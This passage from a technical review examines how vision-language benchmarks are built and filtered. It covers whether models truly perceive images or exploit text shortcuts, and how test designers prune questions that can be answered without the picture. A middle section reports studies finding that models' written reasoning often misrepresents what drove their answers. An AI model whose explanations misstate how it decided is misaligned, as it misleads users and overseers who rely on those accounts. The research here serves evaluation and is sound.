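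The benchmark measures inference as well as perception. Its designers wanted to test what people infer from a scene, so they excluded any question that a close-up of the right spot would answer. A model could identify every book on a shelf and still give the wrong answer about whether two more would fit.

MarrBench (Tang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) is closer to a pure test of perception. It has 54 classic computer-vision tasks, such as tracing edges, outlining cells and marking what changed between two pictures. A model can view each picture and zoom in, but it has to write a program that draws the answer. The program then runs on a computer that has no access to the pictures, so it can't calculate the answer from the pixels, and automatic checks reject programs that contain a copy of the image. Drawings made without regard to the picture's content averaged 0.6 points out of 100.

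Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.2 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2 each. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. The scores include points for partial success, so they can't be compared with ActiveVision's percentages. Tang and colleagues report no human score.

Some of the tasks leave little room for improvement. Gemini averaged 94.7 on the three tasks about the layout of documents, comics and charts, and all three leading models traced all 11 glands in a microscope picture. They earned 72% to 85% of the available credit for getting the rough content right, but 60% to 67% for drawing it exactly.

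Of the 54 tasks, 40 used generated images and 14 used real ones, and the leading models did much better on the generated images. Gemini scored 73.8 on the generated images and 40.8 on the real ones, while Claude scored 72.4 and 25.4. The two groups contain different tasks, so the source of the images may not explain the whole difference. Still, a good score on generated images is weak evidence that a model can do as well on real ones.

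### Ruling out the instruction and the resolution

A model may score low because it cannot perceive the property, but also because it misinterpreted the question or the detail was too small for it to make out.

Asking the same question about an easier picture tests whether the model understood the question. On BlindTest's task of counting overlapping circles, Claude 3 Sonnet gained 63 points when the researchers simplified the pictures, so it must have understood what to count. Rewording the question is another check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 86.46% of the time when asked whether two circles were "overlapping" and 95.18% when asked whether they were "touching". The researchers treated the two questions as equivalent, but circles that meet at a single point touch without overlapping, and some of the pictures showed such circles.

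Testers can change the size of a picture to find out whether resolution is the problem. Accuracy at counting line crossings was similar for BlindTest pictures 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels wide, so a shortage of pixels doesn't explain those errors. More pixels can even make recognition worse. *SemVink* (2025) describes pictures with hidden content that models missed at full size but recognised after the researchers shrank them, which removed distracting detail. Video has a similar limit in the number of frames a model receives. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points on the video questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* when it received up to 500 frames instead of 10.

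Models can also crop and enlarge pictures themselves if they have the tools. The models that Guo and colleagues tested failed 759 times with such tools and 944 times without them on the same questions. They missed fewer details with the tools. But enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth, and the models still assumed that two things line up in space because they overlap in the picture, in 101 cases compared with 102 before.

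A score is harder to interpret when the model can use tools that perceive for it. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of ActiveVision when it could write and run its own image-processing code, compared with 3.5% without tools. Code can measure an outline or count separate regions, so the higher score doesn't mean the model itself perceived more. MarrBench avoids this problem by giving the code no access to the pictures.

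### Encoder or language model?

If the instruction and the resolution aren't to blame, the failure may lie in the image encoder or in the language model that receives its output. Let $Y$ be the property that the question is about, $V$ the encoder's vectors and $A$ the model's answer. For a fixed question, the answer depends on the picture only through the vectors, so

$$I(Y; A) \le I(Y; V),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the encoder produced identical vectors for overlapping and separate circles, no language model could tell them apart.

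Researchers test whether the information survives by training a probe on the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but a more powerful network might still extract it when the probe fails. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the vectors before and after the connector in two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. The probes reached at least 99.47% accuracy on overlapping circles and line crossings, so the researchers place the fault in the language model.

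In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The full models did much worse than the encoders and often scored close to chance. They then examined three explanations for the gap.

- The information might fade on its way through the model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so this explained little.
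- The prompt might be unsuitable. Fu and colleagues trained additional vectors to go in front of it, which helped somewhat but left most of the problem.
- The language model might not use the information. Its multiple-choice answers resembled those it gave without a picture. According to Fu and colleagues, the remedy that worked best against this bias also did the most to increase the model's attention to the image, and they conclude that the language model was the bottleneck.

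Other studies agree, at least for some properties. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that encoders retain the direction of one object from another even when the full model's scores do not reflect it. *Seeing but Not Believing* finds that models often attend to the right part of a picture while giving a wrong answer. This is weaker evidence than a successful probe, because a model can attend to two circles without representing whether they overlap.

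However, probes have an unfair advantage over the models because they learn from labelled examples of a single task, while the model answers without any training on that task. A probe can also take a shortcut. Two overlapping circles cover less of the canvas than two separate circles of the same size, so the probe can use the amount of colour as a clue. To show that the language model could use the information in the vectors, researchers have to change how it handles them and check whether its answers improve.

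The encoder is not always better than the full model. *Blinded by Language* found that models were 10% to 15% less accurate than their own encoders at recognising objects, but considerably better at counting and at relations between objects. Unlike those of Fu and colleagues, Tong and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in the encoder, because CLIP's vectors for their pairs were too similar. Combining features from different encoders reduced the errors, which is good evidence that the encoder caused them. The weak part of a model can therefore differ from one property to the next.

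Outsiders can't examine the vectors in most commercial models, so these methods don't apply to them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show whether a model lost the exact outlines while perceiving them, remembering them or writing the program. Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to classify 8,573 failures by cause, and it attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the scene implies and 5% to reasoning. It based each classification on the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, which can identify the kind of mistake but not the part of the model that produced it.

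### Failure without a shortcut

Even a failure that remains after all these checks isn't evidence of a shortcut, because a shortcut has to score well on some standard test. A model that always picks option C on TopoPerception, for example, scores no better than chance.

A habit that works as a shortcut on one test can fail on another. In two of ActiveVision's tasks, models had to list the places where two panels differed. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and never reported a false one, because it answered "none" nearly every time. It scored zero on both tasks at the highest setting. On a test where most pairs of panels were identical, answering "none" would be a shortcut, because the model could score well without comparing the panels.

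A gap between a model's scores on two tests suggests that it took a shortcut but doesn't establish that it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, but only 75.36% at counting how often two lines cross. It may have answered the chart questions by reading labels and values, which is a good way to read a chart. To find out whether it took a shortcut, researchers would have to test it on balanced pairs of charts that differ in where the lines cross.

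## Do correct answers come from reasoning about the image?

A model that can read every label on a chart may still answer a question about it from general knowledge, so a correct answer does not show that the model reasoned about the image. To find out whether it did, researchers read its explanations, interfere with its reasoning partway through, or look for patterns in its mistakes.

### Written reasoning as evidence

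Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. Training for this kind of reasoning often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't favor accurate accounts of how the model got there. Models can also write detailed reasoning about images they never received.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues point out in *Journey Before Destination* (2025) that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that misdescribe the image, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. They separate the steps that describe the image from those that reason about it, and use other vision-language models to check the descriptions. This catches false descriptions, but a correct description doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer.

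*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether explanations mention the objects that affect an answer. For about 5,300 questions, the researchers used an image editor to remove one object from the picture, such as a backpack. They asked eight open models about both versions and measured how far the removal moved each model's probabilities for the possible answers:

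$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|,$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit. If one answer falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and another rises by the same amount, the shift is 0.5.

The models' explanations did not reliably mention an object more often when its removal caused a larger shift, as they would if they reflected the models' decisions. Some left out objects whose removal had a large effect, and some mentioned objects that hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer followed the shifts more closely than reasoning written before it, although one might expect the opposite.

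Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, started a model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture and let the model continue. On questions about natural scenes that the models could already answer, accuracy was 94% when the inserted statement had no content and 50% when it was false, even though the picture was available throughout. A model that checked its reasoning against the picture would have stayed close to 94%. When the evidence was text instead of a picture, the models recovered from the false statement 86% of the time.

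The written reasoning therefore affects the answer, but the models almost never flagged the false statement, even while their attention was still on the image. They recovered more often on charts and mathematical figures. A planted statement may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

Tools that explain a model's answer from outside aren't a reliable substitute. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same design on questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In the first model's training pictures, all the red squares were on the correct side, so it could count them and ignore the circle. The second model's training pictures also had red squares elsewhere, so that shortcut gave wrong answers. Widely used tools for identifying the words and objects behind an answer failed to distinguish the two models, even though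 only the second used the circle.

### Three ways to answer a question about a diagram

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared scores across tasks and versions of a diagram, instead of relying on explanations, to separate three shortcuts: remembering a picture from training, recalling facts about its subject, and using cues in the wording. They used Wikipedia diagrams because models had probably seen them in training, which would make the shortcuts available.

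Each of the 1,500 test diagrams had four types of question. The researchers also presented the facts in each diagram as a simple graph and as sentences. The table shows the average accuracy of 15 open models.

| Input | Recognising elements | Understanding relations | Linking to knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Simple graph | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
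| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Chi and colleagues expected models that didn't rely on memorised pictures to do better on the tidy graphs than on the cluttered originals. The models did about 2 points worse on the graphs, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they relied slightly on memorised pictures. A simpler possible explanation is that the graphs sometimes contained less information than the originals, since four reviewers judged the lists of facts incomplete for 14% to 29% of the diagrams they checked.

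To test for recalled knowledge, the researchers compared the four tasks. A model that worked from the picture should do best at recognising the elements, because the other tasks build on that. Recognition was instead the hardest task, about 6 points below the average of the other three. But it was also the hardest when the models received sentences, by about 2 points. Roughly a third of the gap may therefore come from the questions themselves, and the rest could reflect difficulty with small visual details as well as recalled facts.

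To test for cues in the wording, Chi and colleagues replaced the diagrams with blank images and repeated the recognition questions. A model with no clues would have scored about 25%. Some models scored about as well as they had with the diagrams, and the researchers estimate the overall effect at about 15%. One question was which colour represented the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without the graph, a model correctly chose teal, and its reasoning was that the channel would have a distinctive colour.

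Chi and colleagues conclude that the models' strong scores come largely from shortcuts. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires, because the first two comparisons have other explanations and the third shows only what models can do without the diagram.

### Medical questions under stress

*Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications* (Nature Medicine, June 2026; an earlier version was titled *The Illusion of Readiness*) applies several such checks to medical benchmarks. The researchers removed images, reordered the answer options, and replaced images with others that made a different option correct. A model that reasoned from the images would do badly without them on questions that need them, keep its answer when the options were reordered, and change it when a new image made a different option correct.

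Leading models often answered correctly without the images, changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, and gave convincing explanations that were wrong. The tested models, which included GPT-5, were already old when the journal version appeared, so the results don't show how often the models of late 2026 fail in these ways. The models' age matters less for the findings about the benchmarks, because a question that GPT-5 could answer without its image, other than by a lucky guess, doesn't require the image.

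### The rule behind a grid puzzle

Models have less opportunity to solve abstract puzzles by recalling medical or historical facts. In ConceptARC, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for both the new grid and the rule. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or incorrect.

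In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's answer gave this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers come from the text version of the puzzle, which represents colours as digits whose order is meant to be irrelevant. Gemini's rule fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong result on the new grid.

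With text input and programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw the puzzles as images. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. However, reviewers couldn't classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids. If none of those rules were the intended ones, people's share would be about 26%, close to o3's.

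A stated rule is also written reasoning, but researchers can check it against the model's grid. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This match is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, but a model could still produce the grid one way and then describe a different rule that gives the same result.

With images, accuracy gave the opposite impression, as the table shows for models with tools.

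| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, for example, so they could understand a transformation and still fail to carry it out. Counting correct grids can therefore overstate a model's reasoning with text and understate it with images.

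These models are from 2025, and the puzzles have been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles and tested newer open-weight models on them, using text only. Each puzzle had ten test grids, so that an unintended rule would be less likely to solve them all. Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These failures don't necessarily mean that the models had the wrong rules, because a model that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would solve all ten only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time.

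### Returning the wrong picture

Some models can mark or redraw a picture as they reason. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, tested whether four models use such intermediate pictures. Each model answered 1,200 questions in four settings:

1. It reasoned in words about the original picture.
2. It also proposed edits, such as drawing a line or highlighting an object, but nobody carried them out.
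3. A separate program made the edits and returned the new picture.
4. The program returned a natural-looking picture with errors relevant to the question.

| Model | Words only | Edits proposed | Edits returned | Corrupted edits returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

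A model that ignored the returned pictures should score about the same in the last two settings. All four models did worse with the corrupted pictures, by 0.9 to 4.5 points overall and by an average of about 14 points on questions about 3D scenes. The corruption also changed 32.7% to 54.2% of answers, depending on the model, though some answers would probably change in any repeat run.

The models evidently used the pictures, but they gained almost nothing from them. Only o3 did better when it got edited pictures back than with words alone, by 0.3 points. GPT-5.5 did worse, and its geometry score fell from 81% to 46%. The drawing program's errors partly explain these results. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, gave the edits the models chose at least 0.96 out of 1 for relevance, but gave the drawings only about 0.6 for accuracy.

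A large drop with corrupted pictures is only partly in a model's favour. It shows that the model relied on the returned picture, but a careful reasoner would have noticed that this picture contradicted the original, which was still available. Ideally, a model would gain from accurate edits and lose little from corrupted ones, but none of the four models did so overall.

### Several images, one answer

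For ASTERISM, Cho and colleagues checked how often existing benchmarks allow the single-image shortcut, using 32,688 questions from 19 of them.

The audit first removed 545 questions that four open models could all answer from one image, regardless of the order of the options. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then examined the remaining questions independently, and a person settled their disagreements. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of all the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%, a total of 24.2%. For MaRVL, a benchmark in which models check statements against pairs of images, the total was 55.8%. These figures depend on judgement. In a sample of 1,000 questions, human reviewers agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3% of the time.

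Cho and colleagues then measured how much models gain from a single image. They replaced hidden images with grey ones and calculated the recovery ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{one}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{text}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{text}}$ is the accuracy with every image hidden, $A_{\text{all}}$ with every image visible, and $A_{\text{one}}$ with one image visible, averaged over the choice of image. Suppose a model scores 30% without images and 70% with all of them. If it scores 61% with one image, it recovers 31 of the 40 points gained from seeing all the images, and the ratio is about 0.78.

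That was the median ratio for 23 open models on questions that the audit had removed because one image or the text was enough to answer them. The median was 0.18 on the questions it had kept. When images from other questions replaced the grey ones, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14, so the difference doesn't depend on the grey images. A low ratio is a good sign for a question because one image reveals little about the answer, but it doesn't show that a model given all the images combines them.

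Wrong answers provide more direct evidence about the models. On questions that need several images, Cho and colleagues compared each model's wrong answers with the answers it gave when shown one image at a time. If the mistakes were unrelated to the single-image shortcut, they should match one of those single-image answers about as often as a randomly chosen wrong option does. For example, if a model chooses two of a question's three wrong options when shown the images one at a time, a random wrong answer would match two thirds of the time.

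In three models examined in detail, 75% to 85% of wrong answers matched an answer the model gave when shown only one image. A randomly chosen wrong option would match such an answer 46% to 53% of the time. A gap of 17 to 23 percentage points remained after the researchers excluded answers that the model also gave without any images, so the language prior doesn't explain the result. In a broader comparison, all 31 open models repeated their one-image answers more often than chance.

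This pattern fits the shortcut but doesn't prove it, because a model that misreads an image may make the same mistake whether it sees that image alone or tries to combine it with others. The analysis of wrong answers also covers only open models. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.9% on 400 particularly hard questions, but that score doesn't show how it reached its answers.

### Rewarding answers without checking the route

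Reinforcement learning can reward the single-image shortcut. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, a model writes several responses to the same question. Each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ based on its final answer, and the training program computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation. A positive $A_i$ makes every token in the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Suppose that two of four responses are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both correct responses get $A_i = (1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$, even if one combined all the images and the other used only one.

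Cho and colleagues trained three models on questions with several images, using five existing methods of this kind. The methods changed ASTERISM scores by between −1.7 and +2.9 points. The researchers then modified GRPO to give more of the credit or blame to tokens that depend on several images. For each token $t$, they computed

$$\sigma_t = \log p(t \mid \text{all images}) - \max_k \log p(t \mid \text{image } k),$$

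where each probability also depends on the question and the preceding tokens. If one image is enough to make a token likely, $\sigma_t$ is close to zero. The modified method gives tokens with higher values a larger share of the reward when the answer is right and of the penalty when it is wrong.

This raised the three models' scores by 2.6 to 6.0 points without lowering their scores on ten single-image benchmarks. As a control, the researchers shuffled the values of $\sigma_t$ among the tokens when training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model then scored 41.3%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary GRPO and 46.7% for the modified method, so the gain depended on crediting the right tokens. The models' wrong answers also repeated one-image answers up to 7.7 percentage points less often than after ordinary GRPO.

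## Removing shortcuts from benchmarks

Test designers can also use these diagnoses to repair a benchmark. The simplest repair is to delete every question that a model can answer without the picture. Those questions are hard to identify because a model can also guess the right answer.

### Deleting what text-only models can answer

Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro from MMMU in three steps.

1. They gave the questions without images to four language models, ten times each, and required an answer every time. They deleted a question if at least three of the models were right more than five times out of ten.
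2. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Experts working with GPT-4o then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and dropped 70 questions that had little to do with their images.
3. Annotators took screenshots or photographs of the 1,730 questions on a screen. In this second version of the test, the model receives only a picture, which contains the question.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The extra options lowered its score more than the filter did, partly by making lucky guesses rarer. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it must have known 53% of them to score 64.7% with four options. It would then score 59.0% with ten, so rarer lucky guesses would explain about 5.7 of the 10.7 points lost. The other five points may come from options that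 GPT-4o could no longer rule out, or from new options that are partly right. Human reviewers checked the options, but nobody took the new test, and Yue and colleagues instead estimated the experts' scores from their answers to MMMU.

The screenshots stop a text-only model from answering, but they don't remove the shortcut, because a vision-language model can still read the question in the screenshot and ignore the figure next to it.

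Asking each question ten times makes it unlikely that a good question will be deleted because of lucky guesses. A model that guesses afresh among four options is right more than five times out of ten in only 2% of cases, and three of four such models almost never do this on the same question. But if each model repeats the same guess every time, lucky guesses lead to the deletion of 5% of the questions. *CaptionQA* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to shuffle the options before each attempt so that a model that always picks option B doesn't repeat the same answer every time.

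### Filtering with trained classifiers

Language models that haven't trained on a benchmark can miss patterns that appear only across many of its questions. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, finds these patterns by training models on the benchmark itself. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure.

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other example into a vector.
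2. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were right.
4. Delete the most predictable examples and start again from step 2, until few examples score above a threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

On SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, this reduced the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000 and RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on 92,000 randomly selected examples lowered accuracy only to 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Deleting the same number of examples in a single pass lowered accuracy less, to 72.1%.

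Some of the deleted examples had evidently encouraged a shortcut. RoBERTa was tested on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It scored 94.1% after training on a more mildly filtered version of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random selection of the same size.

AFLite's classifiers usually receive the whole input, so it deletes easy examples whether or not they contain shortcuts. Filtering SNLI also lowered human accuracy, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove examples that are simply easy.

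Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, repeated the filtering of test examples with 18 models. With the strongest model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, though most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and all but the weakest fell several places on the test they had been used to filter. Annotators also disagreed more often about the surviving examples. An example with a wrong label is likely to survive such a filter, because a classifier that gives the correct answer is marked wrong.

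### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's approach to questions about images. Their Test-set Stress-Test measures how much a model given no images can learn from the benchmark's text.

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of the folds, without images.
3. Test it on the fifth fold. A multiple-choice question's score is the probability that the model gives to the right option, and a numerical question's score depends on how close the answer is.
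4. Repeat until each fold has been held out once. Every question then has a score from a model that didn't train on it.
5. Subtract the scores of the same model before fine-tuning.

The last step distinguishes between what the model already knew and what it learned from the benchmark. The table shows the average scores. Video-MME is a set of questions about videos, and MMStar is the benchmark that its designers had already filtered with text-only models.

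| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains from fine-tuning use templates. MMMU has almost no such patterns to learn, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from knowledge. A blind test and a stress test can therefore give conflicting results. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions alone, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 before fine-tuning, about the same as on MMStar, but gained 13.6 points afterward.

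The gain on VSI-Bench falls only to 17.0 points when all the questions about a scene go into the same fold, so the model can't use what it learns from one question about a scene to answer another. The gain on CV-Bench ranges from about 13 to 18 points, depending on the run and the scoring rule. A small gain doesn't show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a stronger model might learn more of them. Feng and colleagues also warn that a partial-input test misses clues that combine the text with the image.

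### Pruning the questions that score highest

Brown and colleagues' pruning algorithm deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches. It reruns the stress test after each batch, because every deletion changes which of the remaining answers are predictable. It stops when it has deleted a set number of questions or when no score exceeds a threshold.

Deleting questions that a blind model gets right necessarily lowers blind scores. Brown and colleagues therefore also measured the vision-blind gap and compared each method with random deletion. The next table gives the results on VSI-Bench for LLaVA-Video-7B fine-tuned on questions from the same templates.

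| Method of deletion | Share deleted | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random | 54% | about 12.4 |
| Algorithm, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Algorithm, each question type ranked separately | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters for each question type | 54% | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters worked best, and Brown and colleagues used them to make the version they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. For questions about size, the filters target objects close to the average for their category. The fine-tuned model's blind score, measured without the videos, fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Shortcuts remain, since the same model without fine-tuning has a blind score of only 20.3 on the debiased set.

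The gap widened clearly for the two models with the highest blind scores and somewhat for a third. It changed by less than one point for the other four, as expected if they had not learned these patterns. On MMMU, which had little to prune, deleting the 100 highest-ranked questions changed the gap about as much as random deletion did.

Removing shortcuts shrinks a benchmark and can change its mix of questions. VSI-Bench-Debiased keeps 2,362 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Debiasing removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues advise against treating the debiased version as a replacement for the original.

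A model's drop in score from the original benchmark to the debiased version is therefore hard to interpret. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) presents two models that score 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points lower on the debiased version, and treats the small drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. LLaVA-Video-7B lost 5.4 points before fine-tuning and 8.4 after, so a drop of 6.3 is consistent with little reliance on the templates. Blind scores on both versions would be better evidence.

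The choice of questions to delete also depends on the diagnostic. Brown and colleagues built a second one, a random forest, which combines many decision trees and uses features such as an object's average size. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter. Together, the two diagnostics selected 1,132 different questions for deletion, but only 68 were on both lists, so there is no single correct pruned version.

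### Deleting anything that any model gets right

Asadi and colleagues, who found that leading models score highly without images, propose a much stricter filter called B-Clean. It first tests all the models being compared on the questions without images, and deletes every question that any model answers correctly. It then compares the same models, with images, on the remaining questions. An optional step also deletes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark.

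They applied the basic version to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It deleted about three quarters of each benchmark, but luck alone would have deleted many of these questions. If $c$ is the chance of guessing a question correctly, $n$ independent guessers delete a share

$$1 - (1 - c)^n$$

of the questions. For three guessers, that is $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ with four options and $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ with five.

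| Benchmark | Options | Deleted by B-Clean | Deleted by three random guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

Suppose that at least one of the three models could answer a share $k$ of MMMU-Pro's questions from the text without guessing, and that all three guessed independently on the rest. Then $k + (1-k) \times 0.578 = 0.753$, so $k$ is about 41%. B-Clean would have deleted the other 34% of the benchmark because of lucky guesses. This is only a rough estimate, because real models often share wrong guesses. The problem grows with the number of models. If ten models guessed independently, B-Clean would delete 94% of a four-option test.

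The filter also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering. For example, a model might read the picture correctly on half the questions of a four-option test and otherwise give the answer it would guess without the picture. If a quarter of those guesses are right, it scores 62.5% on the full test. B-Clean removes every question the model guessed correctly without the picture, so its guesses on the remaining questions are all wrong and it scores 50%. An equally good model that was not used for filtering, and whose guesses are unrelated to the first model's, still scores 62.5%.

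Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against comparing B-Clean scores with those of models that weren't used in the filtering. On MicroVQA, the three models' scores fell from 61.5–68.8% to 15.4–23.2%, where guessing earns 20%. The lower scores don't show the models' true ability to read microscope pictures, because the filter also removed questions that a model could answer from the picture but had happened to guess correctly. The effect varies, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on MMMU-Pro barely changed.

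Asadi and colleagues also report that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on both. After the filtering, they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

Filtering a benchmark can affect a model's score even if that model wasn't used in the filtering. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, applied B-Clean to two sets of questions about videos of traffic accidents, then tested LLaVA-OneVision, which had played no part in the filtering. On one set, its score without the video fell from 45.7% to 15.0%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is probably because models make similar guesses from the same text, so the filter left mostly questions whose most tempting answer is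 wrong. Models could exploit this new pattern. If the most tempting option on a four-option test is always wrong, ruling it out raises the expected score from guessing from 25% to 33%.

### Milder filters

Other designers delete a question only when several models answer it correctly without the image. *MMGist* (2026) describes a filter that deletes a multiple-choice question if five models average more than 50% accuracy on it without the image. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, has a version that leaves out the 497 questions that all five tested models answered correctly without the image. The table shows how many four-option questions each rule would delete because of lucky guesses alone, if the guesses are independent and the models in the first three rows answer each question once.

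| Rule | Deleted by luck |
|---|---|
| B-Clean: any of three models right | 58% |
| MMGist: more than half of five models right | 10% |
| VMMU: all five models right | 0.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: three of four models right in most of ten attempts | under 0.01% |

Stricter filters remove more of the questions that don't need the picture, but they also delete more good ones. VMMU's filter lowered Gemini-3-Pro's score only from 86.33% to 84.15% and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Open-ended questions mostly avoid this trade-off because models seldom guess the answers by chance. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) applies the same any-model rule as B-Clean to questions that call for a factual answer in the model's own words.

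Designers can also filter questions separately for each model. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same answer without the picture less than 80% of the time, so no fixed list of questions suits every model. They exclude a question from a model's score only if that model answered it correctly without the picture. Out of 4,500 questions, this excluded 39 for GPT-5.5 and 381 for a small LLaVA model. The method removes few questions, but it scores models on slightly different sets and still excludes questions that a model answered correctly by luck.

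Korkut and colleagues propose giving each question a score that rises when text-only models answer it confidently and correctly, and falls when the video makes vision-language models more likely to choose the right answer. They then delete the questions with high scores. LLaVA-OneVision had gained nothing from the video on the traffic questions, but after this filtering it gained 7.4 points from it. Some of that gain is a result of the filter selecting questions on which the video had helped other models. The score is not lowered for hard questions that no current model can answer from the video.

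Whatever rule a benchmark's designers use to screen out easy questions, readers need to know which models they used to apply it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) acknowledges that it doesn't name its screening models, so the effect of any overlap with the tested models is unknown.

### Filters age, and new tests bring new cues

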